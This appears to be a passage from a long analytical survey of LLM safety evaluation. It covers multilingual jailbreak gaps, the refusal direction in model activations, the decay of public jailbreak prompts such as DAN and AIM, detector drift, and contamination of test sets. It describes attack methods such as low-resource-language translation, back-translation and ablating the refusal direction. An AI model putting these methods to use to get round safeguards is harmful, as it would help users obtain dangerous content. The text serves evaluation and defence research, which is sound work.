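| γ | How much harder this language makes requests in general |
| τ | How much harder this language makes this particular request |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |
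| σ | The function 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero, so English is the standard for the other languages.

Suppose that α = 1, θ = 2 and the other terms are zero. The chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.3, it falls to σ(1.7), or 0.85. If this request also has its own gap in that language, τ = 0.9, it falls to σ(0.8), or 0.69. The success rate alone would show only the rise in unsafe answers from 12% to 31%. In the item response model, a quarter of the added difficulty comes from the language and the rest from the request's own gap in that language.

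The answers alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 0.3 to γ and subtracting 0.3 from every τ in the language leaves every probability unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave most alike across languages, kept their τ close to zero, and assumed most other τ values were small too. They tested this choice on simulated data in which half the requests had a nonzero τ. With a realistic mix of positive and negative values, 27% of the 40 chosen requests had a nonzero τ. When all the nonzero values had the same sign, 60% did, which is worse than choosing at random. If translation makes most requests harder to refuse, the method could count part of τ as γ.

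The results also depend on the choice of English as the standard. When the researchers refitted the model with other languages as the standard, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared about 55 entries. That is far more than chance would produce, but any single entry is uncertain.

The model predicts answers well. With one language left out of the fitting, it scored a randomly chosen safe result higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best simple baseline. But none of the baselines used an obvious predictor, a request's average safety in the other languages, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the more complicated model.

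Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others, and concluded that refusals mostly depend on one shared mechanism. A correlation between models can't establish this, because a company that invests heavily in safety training will probably cover many subjects. Its models would then refuse harmful requests on all of them, even if each subject had a separate mechanism.

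### Models that fail most often in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave very similarly, so counting models is more informative. With one configuration per model, this pattern appears in six of 16 models, four of which are versions of Grok.

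| Language | Grok's unsafe answers | Replies showing incomprehension | Unsafe answers without those replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first. They gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English requests and 18.8% of the Bengali ones, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions. English also had the highest unsafe rate across all 61 configurations, but Grok makes up more than a quarter of them and includes the least safe, so the overall rate largely reflects which models the researchers tested. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier studies would predict.

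Grok might have looked safer in the low-resource languages because it didn't understand the requests. To check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for replies that showed incomprehension, and excluding these barely changed the rates. This check would miss replies that misread the request, since it counted any engagement with the content as genuine. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from the affected configurations, and found that the English answers complied in detail while the low-resource ones were short refusals. This makes incomprehension an unlikely explanation.

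The reversal only partly held up on XSafety. Zhang and colleagues sent 3,080 of its prompts once each to 53 configurations, excluding eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, but eight Grok configurations no longer showed this pattern and eight GPT configurations now did. With only one answer per prompt, chance could easily change which language ranks as least safe.

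Another possible explanation is that requests written in English work best in English. Zhang and colleagues doubt this because it should affect all model families alike. XSafety gives another reason to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues describe its prompts as written in English, but most come from a Chinese benchmark, so the English versions of those are translations. They suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, but they don't explain how this would make a model less safe in English.

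Answers also varied more between runs in low-resource languages, where models more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another, and varied least in English. A test that sends each request only once is therefore less reliable in low-resource languages, where safety is most in doubt.

### Mistranslated and harmless requests in MultiJail

The researchers found errors in the dataset because of large values of τ. Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, 11% in total. The 40 worst make up 4.2% of the translations. Deng and colleagues had aimed for less than 3%, although the two groups may have applied different standards.

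Some of the errors change the request completely. In Bengali, hot-wiring a car became warming a car, and illegal drugs became medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

The car request also distorts a broader finding about which harms have the largest gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms, with theft first at an average τ of 4.02 among the 100 largest gaps. The car request supplies seven of the 15 largest gaps, one for each of seven languages. Without them, the average for theft would be about 2.1, near the bottom of the 17 categories. Child abuse, in second place, has only two entries, and one is the Bengali question about medicine. The weapons average of 2.70 is more reliable because it comes from 16 entries.

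It is also unclear why a mistranslation that makes a prompt harmless should produce more unsafe answers. Advice on warming a car is harmless, yet the judge rated 57% of the Bengali answers unsafe. The models may have inferred the intended meaning from the sentence's mention of the car's alarm.

Other requests were nearly harmless from the start. GPT-5.2 rated the wording of 45 of the 315 English requests as mostly or entirely harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

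Native speakers also examined 30 requests with perfect translations and very large gaps between languages. In 12 of them, they found a concept foreign to the culture, such as the FBI or American Social Security numbers, or wording that seemed less threatening in their language. Because the sample is small, Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a plausible cause of some gaps. They acknowledge that their judge may be biased between languages and that they tested no open models.

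### Why two studies disagree about translation quality

Zhang and colleagues found that better translations had slightly smaller gaps. The correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ (the correlation squared). Marx and Dunaiski, by contrast, reported correlations of 0.87, 0.91 and 0.92 between three measures of translation quality and the success of their scripted conversations. They called translation quality the critical factor in low-resource languages.

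Marx and Dunaiski's correlations probably use only four data points, one for each language. They don't give the number, but they report average quality for only four languages. Correlating those averages with the four success rates gives 0.87 to 0.94, close to the published range, although the values for the individual measures differ. Correlations this strong would also be surprising for individual conversations, since each one either succeeds or fails with a given model.

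With four points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.92 or stronger, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The four languages also differ in more than translation quality. Afrikaans had the best translations and the highest success rate, but it is also the closest of the four to English, so the models may have understood it best.

The two studies also measured different things.

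| | Zhang and colleagues | Marx and Dunaiski |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Requests within each language | Apparently, whole languages |
| Translations | By native speakers | By Google Translate |
| Test | Single requests | Scripted conversations |
| Outcome | τ, the gap specific to a request | Success rate |
| Better translation went with | Slightly safer answers | More harmful answers |

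If isiXhosa translations were consistently worse than Afrikaans ones, the item response model would assign the effect to the language, not to τ, so the 1% is not evidence about differences between languages. MultiJail's translations are also mostly good, so their quality varies little and any correlation with it would be hard to detect.

The opposite effects in the last row can both occur. A translation that blurs the harmful part of a request may make refusal less likely, while one that garbles the whole request may prevent a useful answer. The second effect would be stronger in a long conversation, where errors accumulate. In their test of single messages, Marx and Dunaiski found that language significantly affected the mix of safe, harmful and irrelevant answers, but not the share of harmful ones.

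Ifebi and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they altered the translations deliberately. They translated requests into the target language, back into English and then into the target language again. The extra steps raised the success rate from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya Expanse 8B, and from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama 3.1 8B. But some requests may have lost their harmful meaning in translation, and a harmless answer to those would still count as a success. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) argues more generally that unless prompts are fluent, an evaluation measures translation quality rather than safety. A better test would use several translations of each request, all of known quality, and have native speakers judge whether the answers were useful.

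### A direction for refusal that languages share

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change as the text passes through the model's layers. Researchers can read these numbers in open models. They average the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones. The difference is a direction, which describes how the activations tend to shift when a request is harmful. Researchers can then score each new request by how far its activations lie in that direction.

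*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used English requests to show that a single direction in the activations of open chat models controls refusals. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. Such interventions can show that the direction affects refusals, which a correlation alone can't establish.

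Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the XSafety team, extended the experiment to 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that removing the English direction also removed most refusals in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well. The models seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse in all these languages.

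The exception was Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Strengthening the shared direction reduced the rate in Yoruba, but much less completely than in other languages. On Gemma 2 9B, the Yoruba rate fell from 58% to 28%, while in most other languages it fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups lie far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. On Llama, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. English's high score fits their explanation, but German scored lower than Yoruba even though Llama answered only 3.5% of the harmful German requests. Poor separation, at least by this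 measure, can't explain why Llama was so much less safe in Yoruba than in German.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a single model, Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | With the English direction removed | With the English direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
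| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

The English direction clearly affects refusals in all three languages. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik requests worked less well, and Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably change refusals in any language. That is slightly overstated for the Tajik direction, because removing it raised the share of Belarusian requests that the model answered from 24.7% to 71.9%.

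Ivanova also compared the directions at the layer that works best for English, but found that the Bashkir direction most resembles the English one in later layers, so the comparison may have missed part of the Bashkir signal. No native speaker checked the translations, and Ivanova is least confident about the Bashkir ones.

### Whether models recognize harm and answer anyway

Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's score on the shared direction is above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, harmful requests score 4 and harmless ones 1. The Swahili scores still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model refuses neither because both score below 5.

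Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that this often happens. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, at 9.8% in low-resource languages, so the models were still following ordinary instructions.

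They then built a direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, as in the invented example. The separation between harmful and harmless requests shows that the models had some information about harm in these languages.

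Aziz and colleagues also tested a fix based on this finding. They trained a small classifier on the activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and strengthened the refusal signal only when the classifier marked a request as harmful. In these languages, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests, but only from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

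The remaining failures were of different kinds. On Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the requests the model still answered. On Qwen, it had correctly marked 68% of such requests as harmful, but the model answered them even with a stronger signal. The paper's title is therefore more definite than its results. Some failures involve a usable signal that doesn't lead to refusal, but others may begin with a weak signal.

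The direction may also partly detect topic rather than harm. The harmful requests came from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two groups differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in harm. If a Swahili sentence about weapons scores as harmful, the score may reflect only its subject, not the sender's intent to hurt someone.

The Minionese benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues controls for this better by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length, replacing only the harmful phrases. On three models of about 8 billion parameters, classifiers could still tell the two apart from the models' activations in most languages, including Swahili and Hindi. In Yoruba and Zulu, their accuracy was close to chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusals in mid-resource languages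 often fail because the signal is too weak to trigger them, while in the lowest-resource languages the representation of harm itself breaks down.

This fits the results of Aziz and colleagues for Swahili but not for Yoruba, where their scores remained well above chance. The matched pairs may explain the difference, since they remove many topic clues. The machine translations may also explain it, since they could have erased the few words that distinguish a pair.

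Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the parts of the activations that represent harm in English and in other languages. At 0 degrees the two coincide, and at 90 degrees they are unrelated. The angles were about 85 to 90 degrees in the lowest-resource group, and the researchers present this as the geometric reason models fail to refuse in those languages. But the angles were 40 to 65 degrees in high-resource languages, where the models usually refuse, so a large angle doesn't by itself prevent refusal. The study reports correlations and did not test this explanation by intervening in the models.

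Oppong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from their literal and localized requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests also appears in each African language. For example, if the two kinds of request lie 10 units apart along the English direction in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, Hausa retains 10% of the difference. In their main results, the figure was below 10% for 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili on their Llama model, at about 27%.

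Localization made little difference. For Swahili on Llama, literal translations retained 27.3% and localized ones 27.7%. Most other literal translations retained almost nothing. The evidence against a universal direction therefore reflects the languages themselves more than cultural adaptation.

A low percentage doesn't necessarily contradict Aziz and colleagues' findings, because a gap of 1 unit is enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones if the scores within each group vary by much less than that. But some of the results do conflict. Oppong and colleagues found a negative value for Amharic on Llama, meaning harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average, while Aziz and colleagues found the expected order. The two teams used different requests, looked at different layers and built their directions from different languages, and any of these differences could explain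 the conflict.

Oppong and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase. It averaged about 1%, and they infer that the models fail to start a refusal more than 98.8% of the time. That failure rate is probably much too high, because a model can refuse using other phrases. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused 39% of the harmful Swahili requests.

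The models' poor command of the languages may explain some of the weak signals. Native speakers who read the models' answers found repetition, sudden changes of language and, in Amharic, corrupted script. But in one Swahili example, Mistral understood a harmful request and complied in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor comprehension doesn't explain all the failures.

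## The same tests on newer models

Most of the community jailbreak prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 in March 2023 had stopped working by November. Shen and colleagues found this by testing the same questions and prompts on three snapshots of the model.

| Snapshot | Baseline ASR | 55 prompts from large clusters, average | Best of the 55 | 129 other prompts, average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
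| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June results were almost the same as the March ones, but 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November snapshot. The baseline stayed near 41%, so GPT-3.5 had not become stricter about the questions themselves. By November, a user was much more likely to get an answer by asking plainly than by adding a typical jailbreak prompt.

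The researchers then put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the prompts that had stopped working. The November snapshot refused these too, which suggests that the prompts themselves triggered the refusals, whatever question they contained. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard, which could have been extra training or a separate filter. Rewording the prompts restored some of their success.

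OpenAI seems to have concentrated on blocking the best-known prompts. Prompts from the large clusters succeeded slightly more often than the others in March but less often in November. Three of the less common prompts, two of them from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

This kind of protection works against people who paste a well-known prompt unchanged. But the fall from 68.5% to 10.3% probably overstates how much safer the model had become, because it doesn't measure how the model would handle a prompt that OpenAI had never seen.

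### How quickly a detector goes out of date

A developer can also use a separate detector to screen messages before they reach the chat model. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large chat model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a small detector can be updated every week. They used their timestamped collection of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023 to measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated.

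A jailbreak detector trained on the first month of prompts and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Each week, the researchers had another version of the detector label the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests, then retrained it as if every label were correct. When they set both versions to flag one harmless request in a thousand, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Using human labels for every prompt also gave 99.7%.

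The prompts changed slowly enough that mistakes in the labels did not accumulate. But the method needed enough human labels at the start. When the researchers gave the detector only one week of human labels and retrained it every two months, it did no better than one they never retrained.

These results probably somewhat overstate how well the detector works. Most of the jailbreaks in the collection are repeats of the same 76 JailbreakChat prompts, so the detector had already trained on many of the prompts in a given week. It did much worse on two automated attacks that weren't in the collection, catching 9% and 12% of those prompts.

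Collections of test prompts go out of date in the same way. A model's score on prompts from 2023 is weak evidence of how it handles the prompts people share now.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

AI companies publish some of their own refusal tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI long used a standard set of requests for forbidden content. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that recent models were close to perfect on this set and that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety.

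By the time of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI was reporting results on a harder test set called Production Benchmarks. Its conversations are based on real use and were chosen because OpenAI's existing models weren't giving ideal answers to them. The scores below, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), are the percentages of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
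|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illegal activity | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent illegal activity | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 |

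The average across the eight categories rises from about 92% for GPT-5.1 to about 95% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then falls to about 93% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers the GPT-5.6 models similar to their predecessors except on gore.

Some of these sets are probably small. The card has seven gore scores, including those of two smaller GPT-5.6 models, and the smallest set that could produce all seven has 65 conversations. For extremism, the smallest is 53. If the gore set does have 65 conversations, the fall in its score from 80.0% to 70.8% is a difference of only six conversations.

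OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules in ordinary use. With users' permission, it took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last answer. It expected about 0.07% of answers to contain forbidden sexual content. In the sexual content category of the difficult set, whose conversations were selected for being difficult, the model broke the rules in 5.2% of answers, more than 70 times as often.

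OpenAI reports jailbreak tests separately and has changed them over the years. The StrongREJECT scores below come from its GPT-5.2 card, as quoted in Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. OpenAI gives the other two results in an article about GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

| Model | Jailbreak test | Result (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | StrongREJECT | 0.976 |
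| GPT-5.2 Instant | StrongREJECT | 0.878 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks | 59% refused |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks | 91.5% refused |

StrongREJECT had been public since 2024, so OpenAI could have trained its models on the questions, but GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor. A public test can still reveal a new weakness, even if a high score on it is hard to interpret.

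OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. On the cybersecurity test, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this large improvement may come from the choice of prompts, because other AI models wrote them with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models are therefore expected to score worse.

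Suppose an older and a newer model each answer 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts, and 50 of those prompts work on both. If the testers keep only the 100 prompts that worked on the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer model will refuse half. The newer model will look much safer even though the two are equally robust.

OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. This is a good way to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognize particular attackers. But Astra would still have its advantage over older models if this attacker was also trying to defeat them.

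A separate test uses attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help across a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. The attackers were quite different from those used in its training, so the improvement is more likely to be real.

These jailbreak tests leave out the filters that OpenAI uses in its products. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tested three external filters on GPT-3.5, and the best reduced the average success rate of jailbreak prompts by only nine percentage points. OpenAI says its current classifiers make jailbreaking much harder, so the scores for the model alone probably overstate what an ordinary attacker could achieve.

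According to Anthropic's cards, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to most single harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones. It handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai than through the programming interface, where developers use it without them. Jailbreak prompts may therefore succeed more often for a researcher who uses that interface than for a user of the website.

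None of this shows whether current models refuse equally well in different languages. The GPT-5.6 card has no section on languages, and its table of difficult conversations does not break down scores by language. Marx and Dunaiski found low success rates for single requests in African languages, but they tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, judges and datasets change. Even within one table, the scores for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions first released. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only weeks after the company added both to the Astra card.

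### Old jailbreak prompts on open models

Outside researchers still use the old types of prompt, though often on much smaller models. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six jailbreaks, including DAN and AIM, on the 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models tested.

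| Model | Plain requests | Average with the six jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| Pangu 7B | 0.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 2.7% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 64.6% |

Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. Llama 2, released in 2023, did better than both Qwen models, which came out later. Having Qwen3 reason before answering doubled its rate of unsafe answers under attack.

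Some of the six jailbreaks also worked much more often than others. On Pangu, a model from Huawei, DAN produced unsafe answers to 10.8% of requests and AIM to 27.9%. Requiring the model to begin its answer agreeably, a simple trick that Wei and colleagues had tested in 2023, produced unsafe answers to 36.9%.

A short instruction was often enough to block these attacks. Telling Qwen3 that it was a safe assistant and should refuse harmful requests cut its average from 24.4% to 1.2%. A test of an open model without any instructions may therefore exaggerate the risk from a product built on it.

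Wang and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models. OpenAI checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, but the jailbreak tests in Astra's card use prompts from attacker models and OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, so they don't show how Astra responds to DAN or AIM.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes a broader change over the past three years, in which researchers have supplemented hand-written prompts with automated attacks and built platforms that combine fixed and adversarial tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. The prompts in JailbreakHub are a much easier test to pass than a search on this scale.

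### WildJailbreak as training and test data

If a current model refused every prompt in JailbreakHub, it might be good at recognizing harmful requests, or its developer might have trained it on those prompts, and the score alone wouldn't show which. The prompts have been public for years, so a developer could have included them in the training data on purpose or collected them by accident with other web pages.

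WildJailbreak shows how easily training and testing can overlap, because researchers use this synthetic collection for both.

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained models on disguised harmful requests from one collection and tested them on another, SorryBench. To train each model, they had it write several answers to each request, used another model to score how harmful the answers were, and trained the first model to prefer the safer ones.

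Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, used WildJailbreak for both training and testing. They took 3,000 undisguised requests, half of them harmful, from WildJailbreak's training set and another dataset. During training, a monitor found the point where a model's reasoning became unsafe, and the model practised continuing from there to a safe answer. The researchers then tested the model on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests.

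Neither team tested a model on prompts it had trained on, so each experiment is reasonable by itself. But ranking their models on WildJailbreak would be unfair, because Hu and colleagues trained theirs on the type of prompt in the test.

Zhang and colleagues' test has a milder version of the problem. The plain and disguised requests differ, but the disguised ones are rewrites of plain requests, so the two parts may cover similar subjects in similar wording. But the researchers also tested with three collections from other sources. The table gives the percentage of safe answers before and after training.

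| Model | WildJailbreak | SafeUnlearning | StrongREJECT with automated jailbreaks | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 → 91.3 | 45.9 → 95.6 | 44.8 → 93.2 | 49.6 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8 → 94.6 | 48.4 → 97.3 | 50.6 → 98.1 | 48.0 → 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 → 95.1 | 49.7 → 98.0 | 64.9 → 97.4 | 48.9 → 77.2 |

The training seems to have made the models safer in general. If the overlap had caused most of the improvement, the gain should have been largest on WildJailbreak, but it averaged 43 percentage points there, compared with 49 on SafeUnlearning, 43 on the StrongREJECT questions and 34 on Fortress. Between 12% and 23% of answers on Fortress were still unsafe after the training, though.

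The SorryBench results also suggest that training on jailbreak prompts can help in other languages, but less reliably. Hu and colleagues applied their method to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one that had only been pretrained and one that Meta had already trained as a chat model. After this training, translated requests succeeded 1.4% of the time on the first version, slightly less often than plain ones. On the chat model, they succeeded 9.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% for plain requests.

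### Private, dated and regularly renewed tests

Keeping a test private makes it harder to train on, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Researchers found the mistranslations in MultiJail and the repeated bomb requests in AdvBench because they could read the prompts. OpenAI's difficult conversations may have similar faults, but nobody outside the company can check.

Outside testers also have difficulty keeping their prompts private, because they normally have to send them to the company that runs a closed model in order to test it. An agreement not to keep or train on the prompts would help, but the testers would have to trust the company to follow it.

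A tester with a dated collection can instead use only prompts that people posted after the model's training data ends. JailbreakHub and the collection by Piet and colleagues both have dates, but they stop in December 2023, which is too early for testing current models this way. A recently posted prompt also may not be new, since many posts are edited copies of older ones. A tester should first remove close copies, perhaps with the similarity scores that Shen and colleagues used to group prompts.

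Piet and colleagues also developed a way to find new jailbreaks without knowing what they look like. When a message produces a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak prompt from the request. The system then puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the prompt. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

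This method caught 40% and 59% of the prompts from the two unfamiliar attacks, compared with 9% and 12% for the ordinary detector. It also flagged 1% of harmless requests. At that rate, it would raise about 200 false alarms among the researchers' nearly 20,000 WildChat prompts, which is a lot when jailbreaks are rare. People would still need to check the flagged prompts before adding them to a test, but they would have far fewer to read.

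Companies have an incentive to update their tests, because a test that every model passes can't show whether the next model is better. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests of longer conversations to keep up with new kinds of attack. After an update like this, a change in the score may come from the new questions rather than the model.

Testers can solve part of this problem by running the old and new models on the same renewed test, provided that they don't select prompts by whether they defeat the older model. They could also keep some questions from the previous version, as exam boards do to compare results from different years. The item response models that Zhang, Patel and colleagues used for languages allow the same kind of comparison. Both methods work best if companies keep old model snapshots available.

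Testers can still learn something from an old public collection by repeating a check that Shen and colleagues made on GPT-3.5, which is to put a harmless question into each jailbreak prompt and see whether the model answers it. If the model refuses, it is probably reacting to the jailbreak prompt itself. If it answers the harmless question but refuses the harmful one, it is more likely to be reacting to the request, although it may have seen that request in training too. Testing a newly written harmful request in the same prompt would help rule that out.
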